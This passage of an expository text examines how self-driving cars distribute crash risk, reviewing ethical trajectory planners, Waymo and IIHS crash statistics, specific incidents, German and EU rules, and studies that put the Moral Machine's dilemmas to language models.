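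Someone who was equally likely to be the pedestrian, the cyclist or the passenger would have reason to prefer the lower total. But the cyclist can object that the swerve moves most of the danger onto someone who was not in the car's way, mainly for the passenger's benefit. Trolley cases with certain deaths and equal victims don't raise quite this conflict, because one death is the smaller total and is no worse for the person who dies than death would be for any of the others.

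The two rules also differ in how well they tolerate errors. If the real probability of hitting the cyclist is 0.18 instead of 0.15, swerving has a total risk of 0.164 and both rules favour braking. The rule that protects the worst-off favours swerving only if the probability falls below 0.10. A car is unlikely to estimate such probabilities to within three percentage points, so when the totals are close, the difference between them may be mostly estimation error.

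### A planner that combines several rules

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined such rules in working software. Their planner repeats four steps throughout a drive, whether or not a crash is near:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next few moments and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user.
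2. It sorts the paths by whether they are physically possible, free of collisions and below a maximum acceptable risk. It considers a path that breaks the limit only if no better kind is available.
3. It gives each remaining path a cost for risk, travel time and comfort. If no fully acceptable path exists, only risk counts.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step, then starts again.

The probability of a collision comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The severity comes from a formula fitted to American crash records, which depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed:

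Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × (relative speed of A and B)

Here *m* is mass. If a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne truck collide head-on, each travelling at 50 km/h, the car's speed changes by about 91 km/h and the truck's by about 9 km/h. The model separates pedestrians and cyclists from people inside vehicles, and omits age and gender by design.

The cost of risk combines four principles, each with a weight *w* that says how much it counts:

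*J*_risk = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − *w*_B *J*_R

*J*_B is the average risk to all road users. *J*_E is the average difference in risk between each pair of them. *J*_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 to reduce its influence. The last term, *J*_R, gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule. That weight never falls to zero, so the risk to a jaywalker still counts.

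One can calculate the first three terms for the car that must brake or swerve, counting the pedestrian, the cyclist and the passenger each time and leaving the power at 1.

| Term | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.053 | 0.047 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.053 | 0.080 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.507 | 0.927 |

Braking wins easily, mostly because the third term, which ignores probability, has more influence than the others even though the principles are weighted equally. Raising the harm to the tenth power would still leave a gap between the two manoeuvres about 16 times as large as the gap in average risk.

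Equal weights have another odd consequence. Suppose two road users have risks of 0.02 and 0.12. Their average risk is 0.07 and the difference is 0.10, so these two terms add up to 0.17. If the car made a collision more likely for the safer person, until both risks were 0.12, the total would fall to 0.12. The planner would score this as an improvement, although it leaves one person worse off and helps nobody. On a real road, a car can seldom raise one person's risk without changing anything else, and a designer can prevent the problem by giving average risk more than twice the weight of equality. But the example shows that choosing the weights is a moral decision with consequences that are easy to overlook.

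Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights of the principles and the maximum acceptable risk to public agreement. They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, giving equal weight to every principle except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimized only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which did not consider risk.

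Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner's car faced similar risks to the selfish planner's car, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks than they did with the selfish planner. However, the ethical planner had used the same risk estimates to choose its paths, so it was likely to do well by that measure. The simulated crashes are a more independent check. According to the researchers, they essentially confirmed the risk results, except that the two planners caused similar amounts of harm to road users outside the car. The researchers attribute this mismatch partly to inaccuracies in the risk model and partly to the small number of crashes.

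### Risk from another driver's point of view

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates every risk from its own car's point of view. It can rate an overtaking manoeuvre as safe even when the driver being overtaken has not seen the self-driving car in her blind spot and does not know it is about to cut in.

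They also write that the earlier planner neglects differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. That seems wrong, because the earlier planner's formula gives the car and the truck very different changes in speed. Their own planner adds an estimate of how well other road users can predict the self-driving car. It can minimize the risk from the car's perspective (the egoistic setting), the risk from everyone else's (the altruistic setting), or an average of the two (the collective setting).

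In one simulation of merging traffic, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when they could not. Across 683 scenarios, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the egoistic one, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. In these simulations, the altruistic setting produced the highest overall risk because it put the car itself in so much danger.

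The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of such uncertainty are still at an early stage. Of the 683 scenarios, 547 took place at similar T-junctions and only 65 came from recorded traffic. It is also debatable whether risk from another person's perspective deserves the same weight as risk based on the best available information. If a surprised driver might brake or swerve, her uncertainty adds to the real danger. If she would only be frightened, the planner gives up some physical safety to spare her feelings, which may be considerate but needs a separate justification.

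Tolksdorf and colleagues also report an objection that the earlier planner's principles can conflict. For example, when a car must either brake or swerve, one option may lower average risk while the other spreads risk more equally. The planner's weights exist to resolve such conflicts, so conflict alone is no reason to reject the principles. A more serious problem is that nobody has yet shown which weights are right.

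### Small shifts over millions of trips

Outcomes are much less uncertain for a fleet than for a single car. Suppose a manufacturer's cars pass cyclists on narrow roads a billion times a year. If the cars keep towards the kerb, each pass has a 3 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the car's passenger. If they keep towards the middle, closer to oncoming traffic, the chances are 2 in 100 million for the cyclist and 1.5 in 100 million for the passenger.

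| Position in the lane | Cyclists killed per year | Passengers killed per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the kerb | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Towards the middle | 20 | 15 | 35 |

An engineer who moves self-driving cars towards the middle can expect to save ten cyclists over a year but cause the deaths of five passengers, though no passenger would notice the difference on a single trip. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) calls this kind of choice a statistical trolley dilemma.

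The numbers are averages, and a random count typically varies by about its square root. In a single year, 30 expected deaths could easily be 25 or 35. Over ten years, the expected numbers are 300 and 200 cyclists, give or take about 17 and 14. The manufacturer can therefore be almost certain that fewer cyclists will die with the position towards the middle. The certainty that critics find unrealistic in a trolley case is realistic for a large fleet, as long as the engineers' estimates are correct.

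Fried thinks trolley principles cannot handle this kind of risk, in which the victims' identities are unknown, but Foot's principle does seem to apply. The manufacturer's cars will kill some people in either position, so, like Foot's tram driver, the manufacturer should do the least injury it can. It can stand aside only by keeping its cars off such roads. Foot's principle does not settle whether passengers, who benefit from the trip, should accept more of the risk than cyclists do, or whether saving a few more lives would justify making the roads a little slower.

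*The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* illustrates the statistical dilemma with two cars. In accidents involving the first, two pedestrians die for every passenger who dies, and in accidents involving the second, seven do. Bonnefon and his co-authors ask whether society would accept the difference and whether consumers would rush to buy the second car. The ratios alone are not enough to answer either question. If the first car kills 10 passengers and 20 pedestrians over a given distance, while the second kills two and 14 over the same distance, the second is safer for both groups despite its worse ratio. A dilemma arises only if making one group safer puts the other at greater risk.

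Regulators have dealt with trade-offs like this before. Many banned bull bars, the rigid metal grilles on the front of some cars, because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles. The chapter asks whether regulators should treat software the same way. It defends trolley-style dilemmas as a way to show the public that such trade-offs exist. This is a reasonable use, but it doesn't require a dilemma, since Krügel and Uhl's respondents understood a picture of a car driving between two other road users with no emergency.

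A trade-off in software is also harder to detect than a metal bar. If the first eight deaths involving a new model were one passenger and seven pedestrians, a regulator couldn't yet tell whether the car's true ratio was one to seven or one to two. A car with a true ratio of one to two would produce a split at least that lopsided about 20% of the time. The regulator would have to wait for more deaths to get a clear answer.

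## Evidence from vehicles on the road, driving tests and law

Driverless cars have been in too few fatal crashes to show how they divide the risk of death between passengers and pedestrians, but there have been enough less serious crashes to show whether they hurt fewer people than human drivers do. Investigators have examined a few of these less serious crashes closely, asking mostly about speed, detection and giving way. Lawmakers in Germany and the European Union have nevertheless written rules for situations in which a car must hit one person or another.

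### How often driverless cars hurt people

Nearly all the usable figures come from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, because other operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

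The company makes the comparison in five steps:

1. It counts its own crashes from the reports that federal regulators require of every operator.
2. For human drivers, it takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.
4. It raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.
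5. It divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven. A collision between two human-driven cars counts twice, once for each driver, because Waymo's own figure also counts every car it has in a crash.

The fourth step favours Waymo, but not by enough to explain the result. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The figure for serious injuries, which includes no such correction, implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count as low as three could easily be due to luck, but even nine would have been about 85% below the human figure.

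| Crashes with any injury | Expected at human rates | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

These figures bear on the statistical trolley dilemma, in which a manufacturer protects its passengers by shifting risk onto other people. Airbags in Waymo's cars went off 95% less often than in human-driven cars, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent. Passengers and pedestrians both seem to be much safer than they would be with human drivers, so Waymo has not protected its passengers by making the streets more dangerous for pedestrians. The totals don't show whether it could have made pedestrians a little safer by making passengers somewhat less safe.

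Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed analysis in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering the first 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, there were 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read the reports of 977 incidents involving highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. After they removed incidents that weren't real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred under manual control, 736 remained. Only 159 of these seemed worth reporting,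 even counting the doubtful ones.

Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. The cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to tell whether the cars were safer for them. That is 19% above the human rate, but the margin of error runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

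About half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues also point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a careful person could. David Harkey, the institute's president, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

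### Looking for a choice between victims

No publicly documented crash appears to involve a driverless car choosing one victim over another. In most of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the car had little choice to make. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 28 were stopped before the crash, and the researchers judged that 54 were not the main contributor to the crash.

Crash reports, however, are poor evidence of such choices. Teoh and colleagues classified each crash by its type and by who contributed most, but not by who else the car could have hit. A car that swerved away from two people and struck a third would count as a crash with one pedestrian. Companies also redact part of nearly every report.

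The mileage is also small. If something has never happened in *n* miles, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. So 271.3 million miles without such a choice, if nobody has overlooked a case, puts the rate below roughly one in 90 million miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if every car were driverless, the record would be compatible with as many as 35,000 such choices a year.

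The true number is surely far lower. About 42,000 people die on American roads each year, or about 115 a day, and few of those deaths can have involved a choice of victim. But this estimate is based on what we know about ordinary crashes, and driverless fleets have added very little evidence so far.

### Seventeen miles an hour near a school

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and hurried into the road between that car and the one in front. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, but its front right corner struck her. She fell, walked to the kerb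 and reported minor injuries.

Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the child. In a statement quoted by the Santa Monica Daily Press, the company also claimed that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Wessling (2026), in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*, noted that outsiders could hardly check this because they had seen no video. The NTSB has since examined footage from the car and a school camera but has not yet published a finding on the cause.

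The claim, though limited, is plausible. At a constant rate of braking, a car loses the same amount from the square of its speed over each metre. The computer's slowing from 17 mph to 6 removes 17² − 6² = 253, while the human's slowing from 17 to 14 removes only 93. If both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the human starts braking about two metres later, a distance the car covers in about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. A computer could well react that much faster than a person.

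But the comparison depends on the attentive human also driving at 17 mph. At 15 mph, the square of the speed is 225, which is less than 253, so a car braking equally hard from the same place would have stopped before reaching her. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. A careful driver who saw the queue and the children might have kept to the lower speed.

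The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, set out to answer a similar question. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency asks whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It is also looking at speed limits and at what Waymo did after the impact. Neither agency mentions anyone the car could have hit instead, and the car had no passenger to sacrifice. The important decision was how fast to pass a line of cars that could hide a child, which is very similar to Himmelreich's example of a crossing with a poor view.

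Two older crashes involved failures to recognize a person's position or path, not poor choices between victims. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, long enough to stop, but that the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. In 2023, a collision with another vehicle threw a pedestrian in front of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her along the road, its software having failed to recognize that she was underneath.

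### School buses and dark traffic lights

Driverless cars have also failed to give way in cases where nobody was hit. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, met a stopped school bus with its stop arms out, a signal that other traffic must wait. The car asked a remote worker for help, and the worker gave the wrong answer. The NTSB reports that the car then drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. The local school district has reported several similar incidents.

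Waymo issued a software recall over school buses in 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, explains that the regulator wants to know whether the recall worked. Because a company can update its whole fleet at once, it can correct a driving error in every car, but any error the update fails to fix also remains in every car.

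*Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes how Waymo's cars responded to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as the company had programmed them to do. Some also sent remote staff requests for confirmation, which came in faster than the staff could answer. Cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights flashing while human drivers honked and cut around them.

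The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash or an injury, and Slotkin complains that the public heard mainly about the cars that stopped. He is right about the safety record, but a stopped car can still do harm by blocking an ambulance. Requesting help in uncertain situations is a sensible rule for one car, but it works much less well when a whole fleet needs help at once.

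### What developers say about dilemmas

People who build self-driving cars have mostly dismissed trolley cases. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, told *The Guardian* in 2016 that the team had never faced such a choice, and that facing one would usually mean the car had made a mistake a few seconds earlier. An article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, makes the same point and adds that a car that could recognize everyone and predict every death would do better to use those abilities to slow down sooner.

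David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, went further in August 2026. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), he calls the trolley problem a myth because a self-driving car could, in theory, always prevent an accident. The French car magazine sounds doubtful, and rightly, because a car waiting at a red light cannot prevent the driver behind from running into it. The claim is more plausible for dangers that a car can foresee, as in Santa Monica, where slightly slower driving would probably have been enough. But driving slowly enough to avoid every possible collision would make cars useless.

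Developers also have an interest in denying that their cars might choose between victims, because admitting it invites lawsuits and frightens customers. Mercedes-Benz faced a public outcry in 2016 after *Car and Driver* quoted one of its managers, Christoph von Hugo, as saying that the company's cars would save the people inside. The company replied that neither programmers nor machines may weigh one human life against another. Engineers know better than anyone what their cars can do, but their claim that such a choice will never arise deserves more scrutiny than their descriptions of how the cars work.

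### Rare, hard to detect and hard to act on

The psychologist Julian De Freitas and his colleagues developed the engineers' objection into a fuller argument in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020). They argue that trolley dilemmas are very unlikely on real roads, and that a car could not reliably detect one or act on its decision. In an earlier article for general readers, *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, Sam Anthony and De Freitas wrote that there is no evidence of human drivers ever having to decide instantly between two fatal outcomes. Anthony was then chief technology officer of Perceptive Automata, which was developing software for self-driving cars.

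The lack of evidence about human drivers is only moderately informative, because police reports rarely record whom else a driver could have hit. Himmelreich worries that a car in an unavoidable crash may have lost control and so be unable to act on a decision. Detection makes the argument stronger.

Suppose self-driving cars face a million emergencies, of which 100 are real dilemmas. A very good detector flags 99 of these, but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. If the cars respond to each alarm by steering into the smaller group, they will hit people in thousands of situations where they could have hit nobody.

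This is a very good reason not to build a special mode for dilemmas, but it does not rule out weighing risks to different people. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does that all the time, without ever having to determine whether it is in a dilemma. Anthony and De Freitas similarly write that engineers may teach cars to put avoiding pedestrians ahead of avoiding parked cars. They consider this an ethical choice, but one that matches how people learn to drive.

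The article also suggests that publicity about dilemmas may be making the public distrust AVs. That could be true, but the article offers no data on it.

In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021), De Freitas and a different group of colleagues proposed instead that cars be tested directly for common sense. When a person passes a driving test, we presume that they have enough common sense to behave reasonably in situations the test left out, but we have no grounds to presume this about a car. The stopped school bus and the dark traffic lights would both make good test items, because most adults can handle them without special training and an examiner can recognize a poor response even if nobody gets hurt.

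Tests like these have much better external validity than a trolley case because the situations occur in practice, but they are hard to mark. If a delivery van blocks the lane, a sensible driver may cross a solid line to get past, but people will disagree about how long to wait first and how clear the road must be. The article in Communications of the ACM raises a similar problem about speed. In 2007, some students drove at the 55 mph limit on a highway around Atlanta where most people drive at least 75 mph, and caused a long tailback. An examiner would have to decide whether common sense required them to break the law.

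### What counts as a pass

Regulators already test driving systems with specified scenarios, and the marking can be exact. United Nations Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway until a human driver takes over. One of its scenarios is a slower car cutting in. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured as the other car enters the lane, is greater than

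*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The 0.35 allows for a short delay before full braking, and the 6 is a firm but achievable deceleration in metres per second squared. A car that brakes at that rate needs *v*²/12 metres to match the other car's speed. Dividing this distance by *v* turns it into the time *v*/12. The rule also requires the other car to hold its speed and to have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds.

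If the system is driving at 60 km/h and the other car at 40, *v* is about 5.6 and the formula gives 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 metres. The system fails if it hits a car that cuts in five metres ahead. If the gap is only four metres, the formula does not require the system to avoid the crash, although it should still brake.

In a trolley case, no available action prevents harm, so the examiner has no agreed correct answer, whereas "no collision" is plainly right in a scenario test. The machine in a trolley case is given the facts and has to state a preference, but a car in a scenario test has to detect the other vehicle, predict its path and brake in time. A system with no moral views can pass a scenario test, which is fine if the purpose is to check moral performance.

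Regulators still have to make a value judgement about how skilled a driver the public may expect a machine to be. If the regulation assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, the critical gap would shrink from 4.5 metres to about 3.9, and more collisions would count as failures. The British Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is more demanding than beating the average driver.

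Waymo tests its software against a similar benchmark, a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is partly to be expected, because a car that doesn't speed or run red lights will not start most such crashes. Reconstructions also cover only the mistakes that humans make, so Waymo could not have learned from them that hundreds of requests for help might arrive at once.

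### Rules for crashes that nobody can avoid

Germany has given the most detailed official answer to trolley cases. In 2016 its transport minister appointed an ethics commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, and in June 2017 the commission published 20 rules for automated driving. Most of the rules cover topics such as liability, data and handing control back to a driver, but a few deal with unavoidable crashes.

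Rule 7 gives human life priority over everything else. Within the limits of the technology, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9, on choices between people, prohibits distinguishing them by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and offsetting victims against one another. It adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and that those who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

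The ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict the permission to reduce injuries. The commission's explanation, like Nyholm and Smids's argument about planners, depends on when the decision is made. In its view, nobody may trade identified people against one another, but a rule adopted in advance may lower everyone's risk. The commission still did not *require* cars to save the larger number.

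The commission gave its reasons in Rule 8. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may later decide that the driver was not to blame. The commission thought nobody could turn this kind of judgment into an instruction written in advance. It concluded that programmers cannot settle true dilemmas between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical dispute.

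Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, made part of the code binding. A car must have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If human lives are at risk whatever the car does, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law does not cover two matters that the code had at least addressed.

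| Moral Machine question | Ethics code (2017) | Statute (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Protect humans | Protect human life first |
| Young or old, men or women, fit or unfit | No distinction allowed | No weighting allowed |
| More people or fewer | Reducing injuries may be justifiable | No explicit rule |
| Passengers or pedestrians | Do not sacrifice the uninvolved | No explicit rule |
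| Crossing legally or illegally | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission published a report on the ethics of driverless cars. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, chaired the group, but the report did not recommend programming the survey's preferences into cars. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It considered the car's behaviour acceptable if it followed from how the car distributes risk throughout its driving, provided this makes roads safer and treats different kinds of road user more equally. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner is one attempt to distribute risk this way.

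The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles combines both approaches. It requires cars to avoid foreseeable collisions and to take account of how vulnerable other road users are. It repeats the German ban on weighing lives by personal features, and also bans cars from putting the lives of people inside above those of people outside. The policy that von Hugo described in 2016 would now be illegal in the EU, as would the car that Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents most wanted to buy. Robotaxis may weaken this conflict between buyers' preferences and the law, since their passengers don't buy the car.

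The question behind these rules clearly came from trolley cases. Without them, a vehicle regulation would hardly mention choosing between lives by age. Trolley cases had much less influence on how the rules answer that question. The German code came out more than a year before the Moral Machine's results and conflicts with them on age. The prohibition on trading lives draws on older German constitutional law. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, ruling that the state may not use innocent passengers merely as a means of saving people on the ground.

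The ban on personal features is also easy to obey formally, because a manufacturer can comply without solving a dilemma by never giving the car information about anyone's age or gender. But a car can treat people unequally without comparing the value of their lives. If its cameras recognize adults from further away than children, it will start braking later for children and hit them more often, although no line of its code mentions age. A regulator won't find this difference by reading the code or posing a trolley case, but will find it by sending child-sized and adult-sized dummies across a test track at the same speed.

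## Language models given the Moral Machine's dilemmas

Unlike a braking system, a language model (an AI system trained on text) will usually answer when asked whom a car should hit. Since 2023, researchers have put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to dozens of language models and compared the answers with those of the website's human visitors. One motive is that the car industry has considered using language models to help vehicles make decisions. Another is convenience, because few other moral questions already have 40 million human answers.

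### From a website to a written test

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, developed the method that several later studies have followed. A program generated 50,000 dilemmas by the Moral Machine website's rules and turned each pair of pictures into two short paragraphs, labelled Case 1 and Case 2. Each paragraph describes what the car does after its brakes fail, who dies, who survives, and whether anyone is crossing on a red signal. The model is told to name the case that is "better for autonomous driving".

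From the answers, Takemoto calculated an AMCE for each of the nine factors, just as Awad and colleagues had done for human visitors. A single number, the distance, then summarizes how far the model's nine values lie from the human ones:

*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

Here each *m* is one of the model's AMCEs and each *h* is the human average for the same factor.

The human averages are roughly 0.6 for sparing humans over pets and for sparing more lives, 0.5 for the young, 0.4 for people crossing legally, 0.3 for high status, 0.2 for the fit, and 0.1 or less for the other three factors. For comparison, a model that chose at random would have an AMCE of zero on every factor, a distance of about 1.1 from the human averages. A model that reversed every human preference would be at a distance of a little over 2.

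Language models also refuse to answer some questions. Takemoto discarded every reply that did not clearly name a case. This removed about 5% of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, almost none from Google's PaLM 2, and about 20% from the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (numbers set during training, whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). The 13-billion-parameter version gave almost no usable answers, so Takemoto left it out.

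Models don't refuse at random, so discarding their refusals can distort the results. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, report that models give definite answers about species and numbers but avoid sensitive topics such as gender. Suppose a model faces 100 dilemmas about gender, refuses 90 of them, and spares the women in nine of the other ten. Without the refusals, its AMCE for gender is 0.8, which looks like extreme favouritism. If the refusals counted as equal treatment, the figure would be 0.08, close to the human average. When a model has to name a case, refusing may be its only way to choose equal treatment, as nearly all of Bigman and Gray's respondents did for gender when given that option.

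### The models of 2023 and 2024

Takemoto's first results are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to the human averages, and PaLM 2 was furthest away, partly because its choices slightly favored saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain its choices, it often answered that they would kill fewer people, even when they would kill more. At least some of its distance from the human averages therefore seems to come from mixing up who dies in which case.

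Ahmad and Takemoto extended the test to 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024). A GPT-4 version from January 2024 came closest to the human averages, at a distance of 0.6. Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored 0.7 to 0.8, while those with 1 to 3 billion scored 1.2 to 1.5, which is farther from the averages than random choices would be. Among the open models, whose sizes are public, larger ones tended to be closer (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance).

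Newer versions were not reliably closer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1, and Google's smallest Gemma model rose from 1.1 to 2.0 over two updates. An update can evidently change a model's answers to these dilemmas greatly, even though the developer was probably not thinking about them.

Many models also showed some of the same preferences as people, but much more strongly. GPT-4 spared the larger group over the smaller one, and humans over pets, in more than 95% of decisions (an AMCE above 0.9), compared with about 80% for people.

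### Larger models, smaller distances

For *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters. They include Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude models. Some are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Distance fell as size rose, roughly following a power law:

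*D* ∝ *S*^−0.10

where *S* is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters multiplies the distance by 10^−0.10, or 0.79, which is a cut of about 21%. To halve the distance, a model would have to be about a thousand times larger.

The fitted line falls from a distance of about 1.4 from the human averages at one billion parameters to 1.1 at ten billion, 0.9 at 100 billion and 0.7 at a trillion. A typical ten-billion-parameter model is therefore no closer to the human averages than coin flips would be. Size explains half of the variance in distance, so two models of the same size can still have very different distances, though the spread narrows among the largest models.

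Reasoning helped small models most. Takemoto estimates that it cuts the distance by about 30% at one billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion, and makes practically no difference for the largest models. A model's release date had no detectable effect once the analysis controlled for size. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show, and developers have released newer models since. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are also outside estimates, because their developers don't publish them.

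The law describes a pattern among existing models and doesn't prove that size itself brings their answers closer to human ones, because larger models also tend to have had more computing power and better training. It is also unclear from the distance alone what is improving. Some small models in the 2024 study preferred to save fewer people, and it seems more likely that they misread the dilemmas than that they had an unusual moral outlook. If so, the scaling result partly reflects better reading comprehension in larger models.

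### What a small distance rewards

The distance measures only agreement with the survey's averages, though Takemoto describes the result as being about "moral judgment capabilities". Some of those averages are hard to defend. For instance, a model scores better if it shares the visitors' preference for saving executives over homeless people, which mostly disappeared when the visitors set the sliders.

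In Ahmad and Takemoto's data, three of Anthropic's models (Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku) favoured people of lower status, with an AMCE of about −0.3 compared with +0.3 for humans. This difference lowered their scores. Favouring people of lower status is also open to objection, but a model that ignored status altogether would also score lower for differing from humans.

The rounded human averages are enough to calculate how much various departures would cost a model that otherwise matched people exactly.

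| How the model departs from the human averages | Distance |
|---|---|
| It ignores status | 0.3 |
| It ignores status, age, gender and fitness | 0.6 |
| It always spares humans over pets and more lives over fewer | 0.6 |
| It does everything in the two rows above | 0.8 |

A model that obeyed Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics could not get its distance from human preferences below about 0.6, even if it matched people on everything else. If it also always saved humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, it would score worse than GPT-4 did. Many people would surely prefer it to a model with a perfect score of zero, which would have to spare the pets in about a fifth of the dilemmas between pets and humans.

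This odd requirement comes from treating an average as if it were one person's opinion. The human figure of 80% for humans over pets combines people who would always save the human with others who wouldn't, so a respondent with firm views either way won't match it. Jin and colleagues found GPT-4o Mini the least aligned of their 19 models and attribute this mainly to its "lack of diversity", meaning that it tended to give the same answer every time. For example, it always spared humans over animals. That is a fair description of how the model differs from the public, but it makes little sense as a criticism of a machine that might drive a car.

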